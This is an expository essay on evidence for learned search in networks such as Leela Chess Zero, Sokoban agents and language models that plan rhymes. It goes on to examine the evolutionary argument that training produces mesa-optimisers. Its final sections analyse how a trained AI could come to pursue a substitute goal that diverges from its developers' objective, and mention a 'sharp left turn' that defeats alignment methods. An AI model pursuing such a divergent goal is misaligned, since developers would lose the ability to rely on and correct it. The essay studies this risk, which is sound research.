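Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. Its 15 layers run once per move, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a future move in the token for the square where the piece would land.

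They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of the network did not, because rules of thumb are less likely to solve them. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook checkmates on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter in Leela's decision whether to move the knight.

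To test this, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations on one square with those from the altered position. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square reduced the odds of the correct move by as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13% would. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

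One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first's. Setting the one attention value that links these squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million values, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights.

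This is strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. Cruz also found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

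#### When the network finds a move and drops it

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to each layer in turn to see which move the network would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not.

Look-ahead still seemed to work in the puzzles Leela failed. A probe could read the third move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the puzzles Leela solved. But most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace it with a quieter move. When the researchers altered a late layer's activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network newly solved 519 and failed 129 that it had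 solved before.

The last layers make Leela much stronger overall. In a tournament, the full network earned a rating of 2268, while moves read from the layer before the last earned only 1670. But a preference for safety that helps in most games can override a correct calculation in unusual positions. So even when a network contains a search process, the results of that search may not determine what the network does.

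### Plans that form and change in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues studied a network trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to high rewards. Nobody gave the network a planner or a model of how the game works. The network is recurrent, meaning that it reuses the same layers. It runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations for the next one.

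The researchers trained probes to read whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, these readings traced routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first formed an attractive but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

To check that the routes mattered, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations so that the short route read as "never" and the first step of the long route read as planned. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route:

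| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | The same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | The same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move. Early in training, waiting didn't reliably help the network solve more levels. It began to help at about the stage when probes could read the plans well, as we would expect if the network used the extra steps to search.

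Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in a similar network:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
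4. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The network stores these paths in 59 of its channels, each of which holds one number for every square. Erasing the information those channels carried from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Removing the connections through which two competing paths suppress each other left both paths active.

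This is the clearest case of internal search, because the network forms alternatives, rejects some and selects one. The search doesn't depend on memorised levels, since the network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards but solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths. However, the network compares paths crudely. It tends to choose whichever path connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser.

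### Planned words in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line. After a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", the model wrote one that ended in "rabbit". Internal features for candidate rhymes were already active at the line break, and altering them changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

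Hanna and Ameisen call these two effects forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a word it will produce later. In backward planning, that representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that fit the later one. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the word after that will be "accountant".

In the Qwen-3 family, the model with 14 billion parameters produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always produced "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the larger models less likely to produce "an". Strengthening those features fivefold made "an" much more likely in cases where the models had failed.

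Rhymes gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a correct rhyme, and altering its rhyme features switched it to a chosen new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. These models seem to write most of the line with little planning and look back for the rhyme sound near the end.

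Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes can mislead. In the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the most sensitive layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of attempts, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models relied instead on the last word of the first line, so the plan the probe had found at the line break had almost no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the figure for Gemma is uncertain (between 48% and 78%), but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

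*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning, so the result may depend partly on the test. Planning also improved with size in the Qwen-3 models, and the strongest current models may plan much more.

A model that plans a rhyme may not be searching, because it may need to represent only one suitable word. The Sokoban network, by contrast, builds competing routes and eliminates some. The candidate words active in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that it chooses between words, but this is much simpler than comparing complete lines of verse.

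### How far a fixed number of layers can look ahead

A transformer runs each layer once per token, which limits how many search steps it can complete before it has to produce an output. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied this in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, using a task where the network receives a list of one-way links between points and has to find a path from a starting point to a target.

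One standard method is depth-first search, which follows links until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another branch. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers are enough to do this efficiently if the network writes down each point it visits. Further layers let it look ahead before each written step. For every *k* of at least 3, they constructed a *k*-layer transformer that can look ahead

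$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. The first layer records the links, and the second gives each point a list of the points it can reach in one step. Each of the next *k* − 3 layers doubles the range of these lists. If every point has a list of what it can reach in four steps, for example, combining the lists of all the points on its own list shows what it can reach in eight. The last layer chooses a neighbouring point whose list includes the target. Moving to that neighbour adds one more step.

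With *k* = 5, two layers each double the range, taking it from 1 to 4, so the network can look ahead 5 steps. With *k* = 8, five layers each double the range, taking it from 1 to 32, so the network can look ahead 33 steps. Three extra layers extend the look-ahead more than sixfold.

Another design might search further ahead with the same number of layers, so the formula isn't an upper limit. It also doesn't mean that training will find such weights. Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient training can produce the two-layer version, but only with a fixed first layer and specially arranged training data.

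Training can produce networks that search much less deeply than their layers allow. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested small transformers and pretrained language models on star-shaped graphs, in which several equally long branches leave a central point. The networks had to find the path to a target, and the only feedback they received in training was whether they had succeeded. They learned to plan further ahead than earlier work had suggested, but did not come close to the 15 or more steps that small transformers can learn through a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks.

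One likely reason is that following half of a branch doesn't reveal where it leads, so a partly developed search improves performance little or not at all. The same difficulty arises for random mutation in Hinton and Nowlan's model of the Baldwin effect, where near misses bring no benefit. A curriculum can avoid this by making short searches useful first.

The width of the network also matters, because Ma and Sojoudi's construction needs lists of numbers that grow in proportion to the number of points in the graph. That is manageable for a small graph, but a chess position with 30 legal moves at every turn has 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible sequences of five moves. A network like Leela can't represent them all, so its search has to rely on rules of thumb to decide which ones to consider.

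### Search written out as text

Writing out the steps should remove much of the depth limit, because the network can run its layers again for each new token. But the later steps help only if the model uses them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with the board game four-in-a-row. They used another language model to convert 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 models into trees of the moves considered.

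The models' average search depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves. An earlier study estimated 4 to 6 moves for human players, but it inferred this from their choices, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but searching deeper had no clear additional benefit.

Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of each tree best predicted the model's choice. Suppose move A looks worth 5 points now, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Move B looks worth 2 and is still worth 1 after the best reply. A player who uses the whole tree should choose B, and one who looks only at the position after the first move should choose A. For every language model, the rule that looks only at the position after the first move predicted choices better than the rule that uses the whole tree. The earlier study had found the opposite for people.

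For three of the models, the researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and asked for a new move. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When they restored only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in less than 5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

So the written reasoning affected the choice, but mostly through its first step. The experiment can't rule out that the models repeated some of the deeper analysis internally after the researchers deleted the text. It also covered only one game and included older models such as DeepSeek-R1, so it doesn't show that current models have the same weakness.

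### Which training conditions favour search

These cases suggest that networks are more likely to learn search than memorised responses when they face many distinct situations, can do enough computation in sequence, and are trained with a signal that depends on later steps. No study here varied all three conditions separately, so the evidence comes mainly from comparing very different networks.

Chess and Sokoban have too many positions to memorise, whereas tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning, and the best setup chose an optimal move 76% of the time. Inside the best model, training mainly strengthened information already explicit in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed. The model represented forks, which create two threats at once, only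 weakly. When one board was a rotation or reflection of another, it chose the corresponding move little more than half the time. The models may not have needed a more general method because tic-tac-toe has so few positions, but they also had trouble reading boards drawn with text characters, so they may have been too weak to learn one.

The evidence for sequential computation is more direct. Making the Sokoban network wait for five steps gives it 15 extra runs through its three layers, and its plans improve over those runs. But planning may not require reusing layers, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of it in a Sokoban network that isn't recurrent.

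A training signal can reflect later steps even if it arrives immediately. Leela's network learned to predict moves that a search program had already chosen for their consequences. Nagar and Tan used exhaustive search to identify the best moves, but their models showed little sign of searching, so such a signal isn't enough for a network to learn to search.

Ordinary language training gives models a weaker incentive to plan. Suppose a model fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a" instead of "an". The training text supplies "an" anyway, which makes the next word easier to predict, so the mistake increases the loss on only one token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own "a".

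None of these studies compares its training conditions with those in which animals evolved planning. Chen and colleagues compare language models with people, but only in how they choose moves, so it remains open whether similar conditions favoured planning in animals.

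## The argument from evolution to learned optimisers, premise by premise

Natural selection produced brains that learn and plan, so training might produce networks that do the same. This argument is common in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known version and introduces the term mesa-optimiser for a trained network that is itself an optimiser.

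"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser narrowly, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser under this definition, because its designer did the searching.

The argument has six steps:

1. Natural selection is an optimiser.
2. It produced brains that learn and search.
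3. Gradient training resembles natural selection in the relevant ways.
4. Broad tasks reward compact, general procedures more than stored answers.
5. Training on broad tasks therefore tends to produce mesa-optimisers.
6. A mesa-optimiser's goal may differ from the objective used in training.

Step 5 is about what networks can do, so evidence for it is not evidence for step 6, which is about their objectives. A network could search very well for exactly what its developers want.

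Hubinger and colleagues rely on evolution less than this list suggests. They call it "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Their main case for step 5 starts from step 4, which is about tasks rather than biology. Objections to the first three steps therefore remove only one of the two reasons to expect mesa-optimisers.

### Selection and brains (steps 1 and 2)

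Natural selection doesn't strictly fit the paper's definition of an optimiser, because nothing in nature represents fitness and searches for organisms that score highly on it. Selection doesn't always improve organisms either. In mice, a group of genes called the t haplotype disables sperm that lack it, so it spreads even though it makes the sperm that carry it swim badly. But the argument only needs selection to favour traits that help organisms reproduce, which it usually does.

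Step 2 is true of humans, but most organisms neither plan nor learn much. Hubinger and colleagues themselves describe plants as following rules that evolution selected in advance. Humans therefore show that selection can produce a brain that searches, but not that it usually does.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Suppose two species are equally able as adults, but one has 98% of that ability at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second. Selection favours learning when it leads to better adult performance, for instance because each animal has to find the fruit trees in its own area.

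### Does training resemble selection? (step 3)

#### People can write the learning algorithm

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that people will probably write the learning algorithm behind human-level AI, rather than have an outer search discover it. In his analogy, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, and a training run corresponds to an animal's lifetime of learning.

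Byrnes thinks automated search is best for finding algorithms that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run. If every trial of a new learning algorithm takes months, an automated search can't complete enough trials to design one from scratch.

One reader replied with a counter-example, an automated search that had found methods for reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that the search had contributed at most 104 bits of information, which would be useless without a large amount of human-written code. Others pointed to GPT-3, which can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt using a procedure that nobody wrote. Byrnes accepted that GPT-3 is a learning algorithm in a sense, but doubted that such a model could keep building up knowledge without further training, if only because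 its prompt has a limited length.

GPT-3 also shows how training can avoid slow trials, since every document is a short test of in-context learning. Byrnes's objection is stronger against the idea that a learned procedure will *replace* the one engineers wrote, because language models still get most of their knowledge from gradient descent.

Byrnes also expects learned algorithms to run more slowly, perhaps by orders of magnitude, because a network has to use matrix multiplication to imitate operations such as sorting a list. One reader expected a slowdown of much less than tenfold, since engineers can choose an architecture that suits their hardware, but neither measured it.

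#### Culture and the loss of knowledge at death

Some writers use evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods for keeping AI systems aligned stop working. Their precedent is the rise of human civilisation, which was very fast by evolutionary standards.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that leap to culture. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Human culture preserves some of what people learn. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Pope calculates that even if one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The calculation assumes that one brain update adds at least as much information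 as one generation of selection.

SGD has no such bottleneck, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Training also has no inner learner that uses billions of times as much computation as the outer process. According to Pope, even MAML, which trains networks to learn quickly, used only 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, people would have taken that as a reason to expect steady progress in AI, so the sudden leap must count as evidence too. It also points out that Pope considers a fast takeoff possible if AI systems contribute to AI research or look for their own training data. It compares these activities to humans teaching one another, which Pope thinks caused the human leap.

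The response is right that the leap is some evidence, but if we knew what caused it, the leap would be weaker evidence about systems that lack that cause. The cause is uncertain, though. Other animals also pass on skills through teaching and imitation, so preserving knowledge may not be what set humans apart.

In-context learning has something like death, because a model loses what it learned from a prompt when the session ends. Saved notes could then serve the role of culture. But a session covers far less text than training did, so the model loses much less than an animal does when it dies.

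Pope's objection mainly concerns how suddenly abilities will grow. Training could produce mesa-optimisers whether their abilities grow slowly or quickly.

#### Changing every weight at once

A mutation usually has to be useful by itself to spread through a population, whereas a gradient step changes all the weights at once. Training might therefore build structures whose parts are useless on their own. This difference makes complex learned algorithms more likely in networks than in organisms.

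Suppose a circuit's output is the product of three parts, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the right output is 1. If each part starts at 0.1, the output is 0.001. Doubling one part raises the output to 0.002, but doubling all three raises it to 0.008. Gradient descent increases all three parts in the same step, and each increase makes the output more sensitive to the other two.

The advantage is limited because the gradient measures what each part would contribute while the others stay as they are. If all three parts start at zero, training never begins, as in the earlier two-weight network, though random starting weights usually avoid this. Hubinger and colleagues still worry about whether training can reach a mesa-optimiser, since a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. The small transformers that failed to learn deep searches of star-shaped graphs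 had this problem.

#### Fewer steps in sequence

Another objection, from a participant in the online exchange *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, is that different things are simple for evolution and for training. A mutation can lead to ten million operations in sequence if they use little of the organism's energy, but a transformer has to produce each token with a short series of layers. Evolution may therefore easily produce a long-running search that a network can't carry out.

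This limit is real, but it rules out less than the participant suggests. One attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, so at least one kind of optimiser needs very few layers. Recurrent networks can also reuse their layers, and language models can write out intermediate steps.

The same participant thinks the brain is a better guide to trained networks than evolution is. Others list parallels with evolution, such as the resemblance between an overfitted model and a species that can survive only in a narrow niche. The sceptic replies that such parallels are easy to find afterwards, and that a useful analogy should predict something new. That is a fair demand, and most of the listed parallels don't meet it.

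### Do broad tasks reward general procedures? (step 4)

Hubinger and colleagues support this step with a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training supplies *P* bits in total, and the network faces *N* kinds of situation that each require a completely different policy. Making a network that can do *x* bits of search for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits of training. The total optimisation applied to each situation is then

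$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training has to divide its remaining bits among all *N* situations, but the network can use its whole search on whichever one it faces. For example, suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². The best amount of internal search depends on the number of situations:

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of internal search | Bits from training, per situation | Total per situation | Total without internal search |
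|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With ten situations, internal search adds almost nothing. With 200, it is best to spend all of the training on building the search.

The model exaggerates the case for search because it assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. In chess, a rule of thumb about protecting the king applies to millions of positions, so *N* is much smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

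They also argue that search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a procedure for solving mazes. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might produce the general procedure even in a network trained on only one maze. But search takes time to run, and pressure for quick answers favours stored rules. Both pressures apply to an ordinary transformer, because its size limits what it can store and its fixed number of layers limits how long it can compute.

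### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution faced especially strong pressure to encode the brain compactly. Zador estimates that the human brain has 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of every connection would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, which at two bits each can hold six billion bits, so it is about 600,000 times too small even if it described nothing but the brain. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*.

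Some animals have genomes large enough to specify every connection between their neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A complete table of connections for its 302 neurons needs at most about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold around 200 million bits.

#### Does a small genome have to encode a learner?

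A genome that can't list the connections has to contain rules for making them. It doesn't follow that these rules must build a general learner, which then acquires its knowledge from experience. Byrnes comes close to this view, arguing that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives.

Zador draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. Compact rules can also produce innate behaviour, and he thinks selection limits learning to what an animal needs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) falls between the two views, describing the genome as the source of both innate tendencies and the mechanisms of learning. A theoretical paper, *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), predicts that species should rely more on experience as their brains become more complex relative to their genomes.

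Shuvaev and colleagues tested what a bottleneck does in artificial networks. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a larger one. The small network received labels for two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. In each cycle, they trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the improved weights, and used the small network's output as the large network's starting point for the next cycle.

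Compact rules can store a good deal of innate skill. For example, in handwritten digit recognition, the small network had 1,973 parameters and the large one had 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The large network classified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for an ordinary network after full training.

The bottleneck did not make networks faster learners in general:

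- On a set of colour photographs, compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved along the same curve as networks with random starting weights.
- When the researchers transferred only the first layer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, while the uncompressed version took 4.8.
- Networks compressed on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly *more* slowly than networks with random weights.
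- A simulated cheetah with a compressed network adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. Uncompressed networks had often learned odd ways of moving, such as sliding on their backs, which didn't work well in the new conditions.

These results fit Zador's view better than the idea that a bottleneck has to produce a learner. However, the procedure selected for initial performance, so it never directly rewarded fast learning. Shuvaev and colleagues also used gradient descent for both networks and passed learned weights back into the "genome", which real evolution can't do. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to a recurrent network, which performed as well as a directly trained one and had far more compressible weights. This is further evidence that a bottleneck produces compact solutions, which need not be learners.

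#### What changes without the bottleneck

Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so a network can store answers that a genome would have no room for. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning lacks this "information funnel". At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times the capacity of the human genome.

Byrnes argues that the more a model knows at the start, the less it gains by learning, which is a problem for anyone who expects training to produce a learner. A model that already understands a biology textbook can answer questions about it without learning anything new. This problem didn't arise in evolution because the genome couldn't store the contents of a textbook.

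This objection has limits, because changing tasks can favour learning even without a small genome. Ku and colleagues' networks learned in context when prompts were reliable and labels changed often, even though they could have stored the current labels. Ordinary text also keeps introducing new names and facts, which a network can't store in advance, whatever its capacity.

The objection is stronger for tasks that stay the same, like the fixed set of topics in Cagnetta and Christensen's model. In that model, a limit on the network's size can preserve in-context learning, so the limit partly plays the role of a small genome. Language models have such a limit too. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama's weights hold less than half a bit for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, so they can't store all of its training data.

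The missing bottleneck therefore weakens the case for expecting learned algorithms mainly where the answers are stable and few enough to store. It matters much less where the input keeps providing new information. New information is a reason to expect in-context learning, but it doesn't guarantee that comparing options will improve the answer, which internal search also requires.

### From search to goals (steps 5 and 6)

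A modest version of step 5 has already come true. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network able to play chess well without a separate search program would probably have to learn something like tree search. Leela's network does at least look ahead, and the Sokoban networks are clearer cases of search. These examples are too few to show how often training produces search.

The case for step 6 is that training scores what a network does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a network to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The network could learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would get full marks either way. Its behaviour would reveal which goal it had learned only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

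Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why training might favour a substitute goal of this kind:

- A substitute can save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. It is much quicker to dislike pain.
- A substitute can be simpler to represent, especially if it refers to something the network can observe directly.
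- A substitute may be useful earlier in training. A cleaning robot can benefit from aiming at a full dust bag before it has learned how dust relates to a clean room.

Humans fit this pattern, since they value food, company and sex, and many choose to have no children. But early humans could hardly have evolved the aim of spreading their genes, because they couldn't learn about genes from their senses and would have needed an innate model of DNA. Hubinger and colleagues note that machine learning seems to differ here. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so its developers' intentions may be easier for it to represent. It could still represent those intentions without pursuing them, so this difference weakens the comparison but doesn't remove the risk.

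Pope goes further, arguing that human values are no evidence about AI values because each person learns afresh from new experiences. The *Response* answers that, if so, a system's goals would depend heavily on the details of its training, which is not reassuring when developers keep changing the data and methods.

I think the human case shows that step 6 is possible, but gives little idea of how likely it is. The known examples of learned optimisation don't settle this either. The Sokoban network searches for routes that put boxes on targets, which its training also rewarded. Von Oswald and colleagues' attention layer reduces the error on the examples in its prompt, which needs no goal beyond that prompt. Both support the claim about capacities, but neither shows a mesa-optimiser whose goal conflicts with its training.

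### Differences and the conclusions they affect

| Natural selection | Network training | Conclusion affected |
|---|---|---|
| Has no designer | Engineers write the learning algorithm and choose the architecture | Weakens the claim that an outer search has to discover the main learning algorithm |
| Loses most of what an animal learns when it dies | Keeps the weights from one step to the next | Weakens the prediction of a sudden leap in ability |
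| Usually needs each mutation to be useful by itself | Adjusts all the weights together | Strengthens the case for complex learned algorithms |
| Can build brains that compute for a long time before acting | Often uses a fixed number of layers for each token | Weakens the case for deep internal search, unless the network can reuse layers or write out its steps |
| Passes information through a small genome | Sets each weight directly | Weakens the case for learned algorithms where answers are stable and few enough to store |
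| Has many competing lineages | Has one network in an ordinary run | Weakens the case for selection of future adaptability, but not the case for in-context learning |
| Gave early humans no way to learn about genes | Can include text about what developers want | Weakens the inference from human goals to the goals of trained networks |
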